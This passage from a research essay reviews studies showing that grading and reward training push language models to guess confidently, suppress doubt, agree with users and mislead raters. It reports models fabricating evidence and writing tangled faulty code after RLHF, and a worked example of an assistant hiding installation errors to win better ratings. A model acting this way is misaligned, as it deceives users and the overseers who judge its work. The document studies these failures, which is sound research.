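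Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. It runs from 0 (perfect) to 2. When someone gives an event a 75% chance, the score is (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125 if it happens and 1.125 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the chance is 75% therefore expects an average score of 0.375 from saying so. Claiming to be certain would score 0 when right but 2 when wrong, for an expected average of 0.5. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating exactly what they believe.

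Chang and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to answer for their accuracy (the outcome group), their process (the process group), or both equally (the mixed group). All three groups had the same training. When they averaged the forecasts within each group, the outcome group scored 0.277, the mixed group 0.297 and the process group 0.330, where lower is better. The outcome group's lead grew over time. When forecasters were scored individually, the gap between the outcome and process groups was much smaller, at about 0.02. Forecasters with no accountability did far worse, at 0.41, but this comparison is weaker because Chang and colleagues did not assign them at random.

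Half of the process group's score came from habits associated with accuracy in earlier tournaments, such as updating forecasts often. The other half came from fellow forecasters, who rated how useful and well reasoned their written explanations were. The process group's explanations were more persuasive than the outcome group's. Readers changed their own forecasts 10.6% of the time after seeing one, compared with 8.2% for the outcome group. But when readers did change their forecasts, the process group's explanations improved their accuracy no more than the others did.

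Readers' revisions made their forecasts more accurate 85% of the time, whichever group had prompted them, so the process group probably did some good by persuading more readers. But rewarding people for explanations that others rated highly made them more convincing without improving their advice, and their own forecasts were less accurate than those of people rewarded only for accuracy.

The results may differ from those of the earlier experiments because the forecasters knew more about the standard they were judged by. Patil and colleagues point out that participants in laboratory studies of process accountability usually had no idea which methods their evaluators approved of. Organisations tend to have well-known procedures, and employees can satisfy their managers by following these procedures even when they work badly. The forecasters likewise had guidelines and saw examples of highly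 rated explanations.

Outcome accountability also has weaknesses, because someone has to find out what the right answer was, and people can manipulate the measure. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter by Tetlock and Mellers on intelligence agencies, gives the example of the food company Heinz. Division managers got a bonus only if earnings rose each year, so they shifted the dates of shipments and paid for services they had not yet received, at a cost to the company. Tetlock and Mellers also warn against judging intelligence analysts by how satisfied politicians are, since that may encourage analysts to support the politicians' mistaken views.

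### Predictions for language models

Rewarding high-scoring replies could produce similar behaviour in a language model, even if the model doesn't expect an audience as these participants did. It could also make the raters' views hard to keep hidden, because many rounds of training against a reward model favour replies that suit the raters.

The order of answer and explanation should matter for a more mechanical reason. A model writes one token at a time, so an explanation that follows the answer cannot change it. The participants who marked the scales first were in a similar position. An explanation written before the answer can affect it, but may not.

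The human experiments therefore suggest the following predictions, which only tests on models can confirm:

| Finding in people | Similar situation in training | Prediction still to be tested |
|---|---|---|
| Many gave opinions on a law that didn't exist, but most of these opinions disappeared when "no opinion" was a choice | Abstention earns no credit | Models bluff when they don't know the answer |
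| People free to skip the question about Jim bullshitted more if the judges did not know him | Raters know too little to check an answer | Raters let unfounded answers pass, and training makes such answers more common |
| People moved towards an audience whose views they knew | The raters' views are known | Models agree with the raters, whether or not they are right |
| People who had already taken a position defended it | The justification comes after the answer | Models rationalise their answers instead of testing them |

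## Does training press models to answer when they do not know?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model of the time, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author. They told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it replied 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

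The model's three different dates suggest that it had no settled view, since a model with a mistaken belief would probably have repeated the same wrong date. It answered even though the instructions allowed it not to. When survey researchers similarly allowed people not to give an opinion on an invented law, most gave none. Kalai and colleagues trace some false answers to the early stage of training on text, but argue that later training fails to remove them because of how developers grade models.

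### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. The usual rule gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and "I don't know" also earns 0. If p is the chance that the model's best guess is right, the expected score from guessing is:

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

Guessing therefore raises the expected score whenever p is above zero. A model that is 20% sure of its answer to each of 100 questions would score 0 by declining them all. By guessing, it can expect to score 20 points and give 80 false answers, which carry no penalty. Guessing also carries no risk, because a model that gets everything wrong still ties with one that declined. Even a model that picked birthdays at random for 365 people would gain about one point, while stating about 364 false dates.

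Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that declining is never a model's best reply under this rule, whatever the model believes about the right answer, because at least one of the plausible answers must have some chance of earning the point. The proof assumes that the marker never accepts "I don't know", so it would not apply to the shop's blank 5G entry if the answer key gave "The listing doesn't specify that" as the right reply.

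This kind of grading still rewards knowledge, because a model gets the best expected score by giving the answer to which it assigns the highest probability. But a model trained only to score well would answer however low that probability was. It would state an answer it considered 20% likely in the same way as one it considered 95% likely, so a user could not tell which was the less certain one.

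Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards in mid-2025 to see how common the rule is. Nine gave no credit for abstaining, including the multiple-choice exams GPQA and MMLU-Pro, the programming benchmark SWE-bench and the expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam. The tenth, WildBench, uses a model to grade replies to real users from 1 to 10. Under its guidelines, a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with some factual errors gets 5 or 6. "I don't know" could therefore get some credit, but less than a partly invented answer.

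Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and abstention makes little sense in some of them. IFEval, for example, asks models to summarize a web page without using commas. But the rule matters for most of the ten, because they ask questions that a model might be unable to answer.

A benchmark score is not a training reward, so the argument needs another step. In a later version of the paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that developers use these scores when they choose training data, methods and models. A version that guesses will tend to win those comparisons. They give an example from two of OpenAI's own models, which they tested on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

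| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gave more than three times as many wrong answers. When the prompt told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini declined almost no questions. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's, and its errors rose to 76.7%. Without that instruction, GPT-5-mini had therefore given about 6 fewer right answers and about 56 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions.

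The same conflict appears when a developer tries to make a model more careful. Kalai and colleagues had four newer models answer each SimpleQA question twice and then judge whether their two answers agreed. If they didn't, the model abstained. The figures for wrong answers below are approximate, worked out from the scores in the paper:

| | Right, without the check | Right, with it | Wrong, without the check | Wrong, with it |
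|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed far more wrong answers than right ones, but anyone choosing by accuracy alone would reject it for all four models. This shows that developers have an incentive to leave such checks out, but not that they act on it. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scored below an older model on accuracy.

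### Training on problems that always have an answer

The incentive to answer is more direct when the training reward itself scores answers only as right or wrong, as it often does in reinforcement learning on mathematics. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small open models on about 40,000 solvable competition problems. A model received a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the key and 0 for anything else.

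They then tested the models on unsolvable problems. In one, someone erases a number from a set of consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard, the rest average 35 and 7/17, and the model has to identify the erased number. The original problem says that the numbers start at 1, but the test version omits this, so many answers are possible. A model with the ordinary training assumed that there had been 18 numbers, although the problem didn't mention 18. It then did the algebra correctly and answered 37.

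Each question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. On a set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct followed this instruction 30% of the time before the training and 8% afterwards. The other three models followed it 1% of the time or less after the training. None of the four had declined very often before, so the training removed a tendency that was already weak.

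If every training problem has an answer, "I don't know" is never rewarded, while any other reply occasionally is. The model therefore learns to abstain less often, and training includes no unanswerable problems to correct this. In the surveys, permission to decline was enough to get most people to do so, and they lost nothing by it. Permission had much less effect on models that had never been rewarded for declining in thousands of training problems.

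Human raters took no part in this training, so their approval cannot have caused the loss. A developer could replace all human ratings with automatic checks and still train a model to answer when it does not know.

Shi and colleagues also tested a fix, replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions for which only "I don't know" earned the point. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then declined 85% of the unanswerable word problems, compared with 8% after the ordinary training. The larger models also learned to decline factual questions very different from their training problems, such as "where are all aliens located?" Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 99% of these. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, hardly changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of the training.

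Training on unanswerable problems reduced accuracy on solvable ones. Most losses were between 0 and 5 percentage points, though the three Qwen models lost 7 to 10 points on a test of 40 competition problems. When half the training problems were unanswerable, one model's average accuracy fell from about 55% to 45%.

The results support the conclusion that models learned to spot defective questions, which is narrower than Shi and colleagues' conclusion that models learn to recognise the limits of their own knowledge. "I don't know" still earned 0 on a solvable problem, even one far too hard for the model, so the reward continued to favour guessing on solvable problems. In the shop, this training would help with the blank 5G entry but not with a fact that the clerk had forgotten.

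The tests also don't show how often the retrained models would decline to answer ordinary factual questions, since all the answerable questions were about mathematics. The models would probably be somewhat too cautious, because training would have rewarded some of them for giving up on problems they could have solved. Another model had written the unanswerable problems, and when Shi and colleagues checked a sample by hand, about 13% were not properly unanswerable.

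### How raters and reward models treat doubt

Right-or-wrong grading explains why a model would guess, but not why it would sound confident. A grader with an answer key will usually give "I think it's Paris" the same point as "It's Paris". Approval training could explain the confident tone, because raters respond to the wording as well as the answer.

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) studied four sets of human comparisons used to train a public reward model. They counted expressions of doubt ("I'm not sure, maybe") and certainty ("I'm 100% certain") in the replies that raters chose and rejected. Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of the rejected replies and 4.47% of the chosen ones. When raters compared a doubtful reply with a plain statement, they preferred the doubtful one 9% less often.

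Raters also chose plain statements 9% more often than replies that declared their certainty. A plain statement seems to have the advantage of sounding confident without declaring certainty. In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people hard questions about capital cities with only the opening words of an AI's answer. Participants were willing to rely on answers beginning "The answer is" nearly 90% of the time, about as often as those beginning "I'm certain it's". When the opening expressed doubt, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

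Doubtful replies may also have been worse replies, so the comparisons do not prove that raters punish honesty. In the models that Zhou and colleagues tested, answers that expressed doubt were right 32% of the time, compared with 53% for answers that expressed certainty. A rater who cared only about accuracy would then reject more of the doubtful ones.

The reward model trained on these comparisons favored plain over doubtful wording much more strongly than the raters did. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities with replies built around common phrases. Plain wording scored 4.03 on average, emphatic wording 0.82 and doubtful wording −1.86. If those scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the 5.89-point gap between plain and doubtful wording predicts that a rater would choose the plain version more than 99% of the time, whereas the real raters favored it only slightly. Part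 of the gap may come from the odd test replies, some of which were just phrases like "I think it's", but a reward model can evidently turn a mild human preference into a heavy penalty for doubtful wording.

A better test keeps the answer the same and changes only the wording. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) did this with five reward models, four recent ones and an older one that Zhou and colleagues had also used. Each model scored answers in two versions, "The answer is X" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". The questions covered general knowledge, reasoning and school mathematics.

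Fein and colleagues argue that a good reward model should rank the replies in this order:

1. a right answer, stated directly
2. a right answer with doubt
3. a wrong answer with doubt
4. a wrong answer, stated directly

All five reward models scored the direct wrong answer higher than the doubtful one, reversing the intended order. Their accuracy in choosing right answers over wrong ones also fell by an average of 22.6% when the right answer expressed doubt.

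Fein and colleagues also adapted a test by Jixuan Leng and colleagues, which attached confidence ratings from 0 to 10 to answers and recorded how reward models scored them. Fein and colleagues used the labels "low", "medium" and "high" instead. A reward model that uses confidence sensibly should give the "high" label the best score on questions it judges correctly and the "low" label the best score on the others. The correlation between the best-scoring label and correctness was 0.35 for the best of the five reward models and practically zero for the worst.

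This penalty on doubt seems to be separate from the reward models' ability to judge quality. Fein and colleagues found a direction in each model's internal activity that distinguished doubtful from direct wording, and subtracted it before the model produced its score. Afterwards, each reward model scored the direct version higher when it could identify the right answer, and the doubtful version higher when it could not. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%, so the penalty had not been helping them choose better replies.

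Fein and colleagues did not test how much less often a language model expresses doubt after a developer trains it against such a reward model. Zhou and colleagues offer some evidence from three models in the GPT-3 family. The version trained only on text and the one also trained on sample answers both expressed doubt more often than certainty. The version trained with RLHF expressed certainty more often than doubt. The three models may have differed in other ways, and all are now old.

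Models often have a usable signal of doubt that their wording does not convey. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked small open models the same trivia questions several times and counted a model as uncertain if its answers differed in meaning. They compared this uncertainty with how doubtful the answers sounded. For Llama 3.1, the correlation was 0.59 on one set of questions, 0.38 on another and 0.05 on a third. The lowest figure exaggerates the problem, because a model that says "I don't know" every time sounds doubtful but counts as certain under this method. Even so, many false answers came from questions on which the model's answers varied but it stated one of them without hedging.

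### Questions with a piece missing

*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested what an ordinary user sees when a model does not know the answer. Five open models were given 142 factual questions, each once in full and once without the person or thing it was about. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?", to which a sensible reply would be to ask which chief.

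The five models did this, or declined, 33.7% of the time overall, and their individual rates ranged from 31.7% to 35.9%. Otherwise they answered, and 52.0% of those answers were wrong, compared with 39.1% of answers to the complete questions. The models mentioned that something was missing, or named the person or thing they had assumed, in only 27 of the 471 answers.

Of all the wrong answers, 75.3% expressed no doubt. Only 2.1% were emphatic. Most were plain statements, the style that raters preferred in the comparisons that Zhou and colleagues examined. Wrong answers expressed doubt 27.3% of the time when the question had a piece missing and 22.3% of the time when it was complete, a difference that could be due to chance. A user could not have told from the wording that the model had filled in the missing part of the question.

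The models answered about two thirds of the time, whereas only about a third of people in the surveys gave an opinion on the invented law. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the invented law had no right answer, while some of the shortened questions still contained strong clues. Nearly half of the models' answers to them were correct. The models were also told to answer "accurately and concisely", with no mention of asking for clarification, and Sadi and colleagues did not test whether offering that option would have changed the results. The models resembled people more closely in how they reached their answers. Like people who guess what an invented policy is about, they apparently settled on a likely chief and answered about him, and they rarely said so.

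Sadi and colleagues connect the guessing to accuracy-based grading, but their study compared questions, not training methods, so it cannot confirm the cause. Their marking also gives an accidental example of how such grading comes about. The two people who marked the replies had agreed closely, but a later check found that they had counted many requests for clarification as wrong answers, although the study's rules classed these as abstentions. Sadi and colleagues had to correct 247 marks. Models rewarded according to the original marks would have learned not to ask for clarification.

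### Is the pressure to answer inevitable?

Models differ widely in how often they guess. The SimpleQA results from Kalai and colleagues allow a simple measure of this. It takes the questions that a model failed to answer correctly and asks how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining. The shares below are approximate and come from the runs without the consistency check or any instruction to guess:

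| Model | Share of missed questions answered anyway |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 86% |
| Grok 4 | 92% |
| o4-mini | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97% |

A model that did nothing but maximise its score under right-or-wrong grading would be close to 100%, as o4-mini and Gemini 3 Pro were.

The spread is good evidence that capable models don't have to bluff. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* also argues that, although some questions will always be unanswerable, models can abstain when they are uncertain. GPT-5-mini did at least as well as o4-mini when both had to guess, yet it declined to answer about three quarters of the questions it didn't answer correctly. OpenAI may have used a reward that didn't favour guessing, or its training may have encouraged guessing and OpenAI may have trained the habit away afterwards. We can't tell which from the figures.

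A low error rate can also hide right answers that a model withheld, so a model that declined every question would score a perfect 0%. Some of o4-mini's wrong answers could be sincere mistakes rather than bluffs, and a reward for saying "I don't know" would do little to correct those false beliefs.

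## Do the judges in training catch unfounded answers?

Most raters in approval training have no answer key and only a few minutes to judge each reply, so they rate a bluff as highly as a well-founded answer unless they notice the difference. If they rarely notice, the model can usually bluff without penalty, like Petrocelli's participants with lenient or ignorant judges.

### Correct, approved or highly scored

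Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three rewards:

- The oracle reward is what the developer really wants, such as a correct answer. Establishing it usually takes experts without a time limit, which costs too much for large-scale training.
- The human reward is the verdict of an individual person in limited time.
- The training reward is a cheap automatic substitute for that verdict, usually the score from a reward model.

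Reinforcement learning directly raises only the training reward. It also makes answers more accurate if accurate answers score well. Suppose raters favour answers that quote a source, because good answers often do, but they rarely have time to check the quotation. The reward model will learn to score quotations highly, and the language model will learn to supply them, real or invented. Because the reward model learned this preference from the raters, they will then approve more answers even though no more of them are right.

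### Three minutes to check a story

Wen and colleagues tested this on two tasks. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. They trained one version with a general reward model, based on the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' replies. They trained another with a task-specific reward model, which predicted people's verdicts on arguments about such passages.

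In the second task, a model wrote Python programs. There were too few human ratings to train a reward model, so Wen and colleagues looked at how people check code. Their participants wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers set the training reward to 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests in the dataset and 0 otherwise.

Human judges then assessed the models' answers to 250 questions per task. For the reading task, 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For the programming task, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The judges earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

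| | Rise in approval | Wrong answers that judges approved | Verdicts that were mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. With the task-specific reward model, the judges did worse than chance after RLHF. They were no lazier than before, still using the full three minutes on the reading questions and spending slightly longer on the programs. But most people need about 15 minutes to read 5,000 tokens, so in three minutes the judges could only skim the passage or search it for the model's evidence.

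RLHF made the reading models' invented evidence more convincing. The models made up quotations and statistics both before and after RLHF, but the evidence invented before RLHF was sometimes irrelevant or even supported the other option. After RLHF, it fitted the answer. The models also argued consistently for one option after RLHF, whereas before it their arguments sometimes switched from one option to the other partway through.

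The trained programming model wrote faulty programs with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Judges who could not follow the code had to rely on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One program passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the tests in the dataset. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests, and its code was clear enough for a reader to find the error easily.

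### An experiment with most of the story missing

These were small models of about 7 billion parameters, and the training had a serious flaw. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran the reading task with the general reward model in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, and their trained models gave the same letter for about 98% of questions. The original code had cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens during training. They asked GPT-4o whether the questions could still be answered from the remaining text, and it judged that about 86–88% could not. The reward model had received only the question, the options and the argument, without any of the story.

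Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both models, switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they removed the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not rerun the other two set-ups or repeat the human judging, but they found that the code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

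Wen's team replied that the limited information was intentional, because real raters often can't check everything either. That is a fair reason to study such conditions, but the 2024 paper presents the training as standard practice and does not mention the cuts. Its results are therefore poor evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models more misleading.

These results are better evidence of what happens when a model must answer without grounds and its answer is easily accepted. The model had to choose an option about a story it had mostly not seen, and it was rewarded by a judge that had not seen the story either. The people who bullshitted most in the Jim experiment were in much the same position. When Chandna and colleagues gave the story to both the model and the judge, training improved the model's answers instead. They made both changes together, so we can't tell which mattered more.

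The flaw also doesn't explain why the arguments misled people. The human judges had the whole passage and still approved 70.2% of the wrong answers from one of the trained models.

### How much can real raters check?

Commercial raters may have more time than Wen's judges, but their working conditions can still make checking difficult. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) quotes a newspaper interview with a woman who rated answers for Google's Gemini models. Her employer cut her time per task from 30 minutes to 15, and in that time she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words, sometimes more.

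Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* reports that Google told contractors in 2024 to stop skipping questions outside their expertise. Under earlier guidelines, raters were supposed to skip a task if they lacked critical expertise in, for example, coding or mathematics. Google responded that the ratings did not directly affect its algorithms. If the report is right, the raters themselves had to give verdicts on claims they could not assess.

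A rater's explanation doesn't prove that they checked anything. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose between pairs of AI replies and then justified their choices. On some trials, the next page presented the reply they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps. One had chosen a reasonable explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star. The substitute described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it for "specific and accurate information". Real training doesn't swap replies, so the experiment doesn't measure how often raters approve false claims, but it shows that people can easily justify a choice they didn't make.

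Bad ratings are also hard to detect afterwards. When Wu deliberately reversed 10% of the preferences in a training set, the reward model's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Hiring more raters cancels out random mistakes, but not mistakes they all make because of the same deadline. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) make a similar argument about stress in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, but have not yet tested it.

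### Newer models and AI judges

Developers increasingly use other models as judges. These judges are not under time pressure, but they may still approve answers too easily. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 AI judges that rated replies one at a time, without a reference answer. Their scores clustered near the top of the scale because most replies look good in isolation.

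In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Chenyu Zhou (2026) trained a model using a judge that had no answer key. The model, a Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers, and learned to produce more of the kind it approved. Its approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, but the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. Larger judges from the same family and judges from other companies also approved more of the model's wrong answers after it was trained. A judge with 14 billion parameters approved 57% of them before the training and 77% afterwards.

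The accuracy was so low because Zhou had kept the model from writing out its reasoning. This matters because the gap between approval and accuracy depends on how many wrong answers there are to pass:

approval − accuracy = (share of answers that are wrong × share of wrong answers passed) − (share of answers that are right × share of right answers rejected)

If a model is right 20% of the time and its judge passes every right answer and 90% of the wrong ones, the judge approves 92% of its answers, a gap of 72 points between approval and accuracy. If the model is right 90% of the time, the gap cannot exceed 10 points even if the judge passes everything. When Zhou let the model reason, its accuracy was about 84% and the gap after training was under 9 points. Stronger models should therefore gain less from fooling a judge on tasks they have mastered, but they may still gain a lot on the hardest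 tasks, which are also the hardest to check.

The judge could often have caught these errors, but as with Petrocelli's friendly professor, its knowledge made little difference when it didn't use it. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging, the share of wrong answers it passed fell from 72% to about 1%.

Evidence from people judging newer models is less direct. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people. The training and prompting methods that made the models more persuasive about politics also made their claims less accurate. This shows that optimising a model for its effect on listeners can reduce accuracy, even when the model is much more capable than the ones Wen and colleagues used. However, the drop came from methods aimed at persuasion and was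 not an accidental result of ordinary approval training.

### Raters who see only part of the work

Raters can't judge some work from the reply alone. If a chatbot searches the web before answering, the rater may see the answer but not the pages it found. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) showed mathematically that this can lead to two kinds of failure.

In their first example, an assistant installs software and the rater sees only a log. The assistant has installed some graphics drivers, worth 1 point, and can either stop or try to install a second program, CUDA. Half of all attempts succeed. Suppose a success brings the total to 11 points and a failure brings it to −4. The assistant can also suppress error messages, and a failure hidden this way brings the total to −7 because the user dislikes concealment.

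If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater can't tell whether the assistant stopped or hid a failure. A rater who thinks there is a one in four chance of a hidden failure values such a log at ¼ × (−7) + ¾ × 1 = −1. The average values are:

| Assistant's choice | True value | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −1 |
| Try to install CUDA and log any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
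| Try to install CUDA and hide any error | 2 | 5 |

Training on this rater's preferences favours hiding errors, although logging them is better for the user. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the assistant gains by making its results look better than they are. A more suspicious rater, who thought the chance of a hidden failure was above 62.5%, would prevent it here by preferring an honest error message to a silent log.

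Too much suspicion can cause the other failure, overjustification, in which the assistant accepts a worse result for the user in order to make a good impression. Suppose the assistant has installed the programming language Python, worth 1 point, and could add a package called NumPy. Success brings the total to 6, or to 4 if the assistant also produces a long report that the user doesn't want to read. Failure brings the total to 0 and always shows in the log. As before, half the attempts succeed, but a successful installation without the report doesn't show in the log. When the log shows nothing about NumPy, the rater believes there is only a 10% chance that it was installed, and so values the outcome at 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5.

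| Assistant's choice | True value | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after Python | 1 | 1.5 |
| Try to install NumPy without a report | 3 | 0.75 |
| Try to install NumPy with a long report | 2 | 2 |

Training now favours the long report, which costs the user an average of 1 point and serves only to convince the rater.

Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these failures must occur whenever training on partial views favours a policy that is not the best, and the best policy does not look best to the rater. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log and that raters choose sensibly given their beliefs, so real raters may well do worse. A developer who knew exactly what the rater believed could correct the training in the NumPy example, but might not be able to in the CUDA example, because successful installations leave the same log whether or not the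 assistant was set to hide errors.

The theory explains why training rewards misleading work when raters are easy to satisfy, but it doesn't establish whether that work is bullshit in Frankfurt's sense, which is speech made without regard for the truth. An assistant that hides only its failures is responding to the facts, as a liar does. Training rewards a bluff and a lie equally if they look the same to the rater.

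### What can automatic checks reach?

A good automatic check needs no rater and is much less likely to pass an unfounded answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code, formal logic, games and factual questions that can be checked against a database among the areas where such checks work. When Zhou rewarded exact matches with the answer key instead of the judge's approval, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the gap between approval and accuracy stayed almost the same. Models that Wen and colleagues trained directly on correctness gave more right answers and misled people far less often when they were wrong. The reading model's explanations were generally unconvincing because its training hadn't rewarded it for improving them.

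But the reward in Wen's original programming experiment was automatic too. It used two simple tests per problem, although the dataset had an average of 34. Training on the full set of tests produced much less misleading code. An automatic check can therefore be too easy to pass if it covers too little. *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that "verifiable is not the same as un-gameable". It rates the risk of gaming as low for exact answers in mathematics and high for rewards based on how a model searches the web, such as whether it cites sources or avoids redundant searches.

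Even a factual question with a known answer may need a judge to decide whether a paragraph of text matches the answer key. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that weaker AI judges may accept wrong answers if they are very long.

For most everyday requests, no program can decide whether the reply is right. A summary, for example, has many acceptable versions. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), giving an AI judge a reference answer greatly improved its accuracy on questions with one right answer. On summaries, the reference answer led the judge to mark some correct sentences as wrong, although the size of this effect depended on the scoring method. Advice is hard to check because even experts have to work out what a good answer would be. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of business advice for executives, has ideal answers from experts for only 33 of its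 413 questions.

Forecasts are a partial exception. Developers can use the Brier score to reward accurate probabilities automatically, but only once the outcome is known. They can train on past events, as long as the model hasn't already read what happened. This scoring doesn't help much with forecasts about the next 20 years, or with questions about what would have happened if a company had made a different decision.

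Developers try to extend checking to such tasks with rubrics, lists of criteria that a judge model marks one by one. A rubric for medical advice might include mentioning a drug's side effects and recommending a visit to a doctor. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that training against a weak judge produced large gains that stronger judges did not confirm. The weak judge gave credit for half-met criteria and for points the reply only implied. A stronger judge reduced the problem but could still mark only what was on the list. When rubrics left out important kinds of error, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original.

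Approval training also remains attractive because automatic checks don't improve everything. According to *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), training with an automatic check soon stopped improving open-ended replies, while training with a reward model kept improving them and did nearly as well on mathematics. However, other models judged the open-ended replies, so some of that improvement may be in how good the replies look.

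## What happens when the judge likes to be agreed with?

Some judges accept an unfounded answer because they like its conclusion. Petrocelli's students bullshitted more for a professor who shared their views than for one who opposed them, and people who rate a chatbot's replies may be similarly lenient towards replies that agree with the user. Suppose one customer of the online shop writes that a phone probably has 5G, and another that it probably doesn't. If customers give higher ratings to replies that agree with them, a chatbot trained on those ratings could learn to tell the first customer that the phone has 5G and the second that it doesn't.

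### Do raters prefer agreement?

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) ran the first thorough test of the idea that human ratings encourage sycophancy. They examined five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all trained with human feedback. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it. Their accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. When the user questioned an answer and asked "Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

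To find out whether raters had encouraged this, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of human comparisons. They had GPT-4 compare the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and how well they matched the user's views. They then used a statistical model to predict the raters' choices from these features, and it was right on 71.3% of new pairs. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors. But no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful replies.

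Favouring agreement is not always a fault, because users are often right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore used a grader that took into account whether the user's claim was valid. They applied it to three sets of human comparisons. The margins below are the percentage of pairs in which the chosen reply was the more agreeable one, minus the percentage in which it was the less agreeable one:

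| Comparisons | Who chose | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers imagining that they had written the request | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of an open website | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | People in five countries, for a study of diverse values | +1.5 | −2.3 |

In all three sets, the two replies were most often equally agreeable. The overall preference for agreement was small, and much of it came from cases where the user deserved agreement. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where people clearly favoured replies that endorsed invalid claims about morals and relationships.

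### How training enlarges a small preference

A small preference in the ratings can still have a large effect on the model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how large. They started from the usual aim of RLHF, a high reward minus the penalty for change. If training achieved this aim perfectly, the probability of each reply would change as follows:

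new probability = old probability × e^(β × reward) ÷ Z

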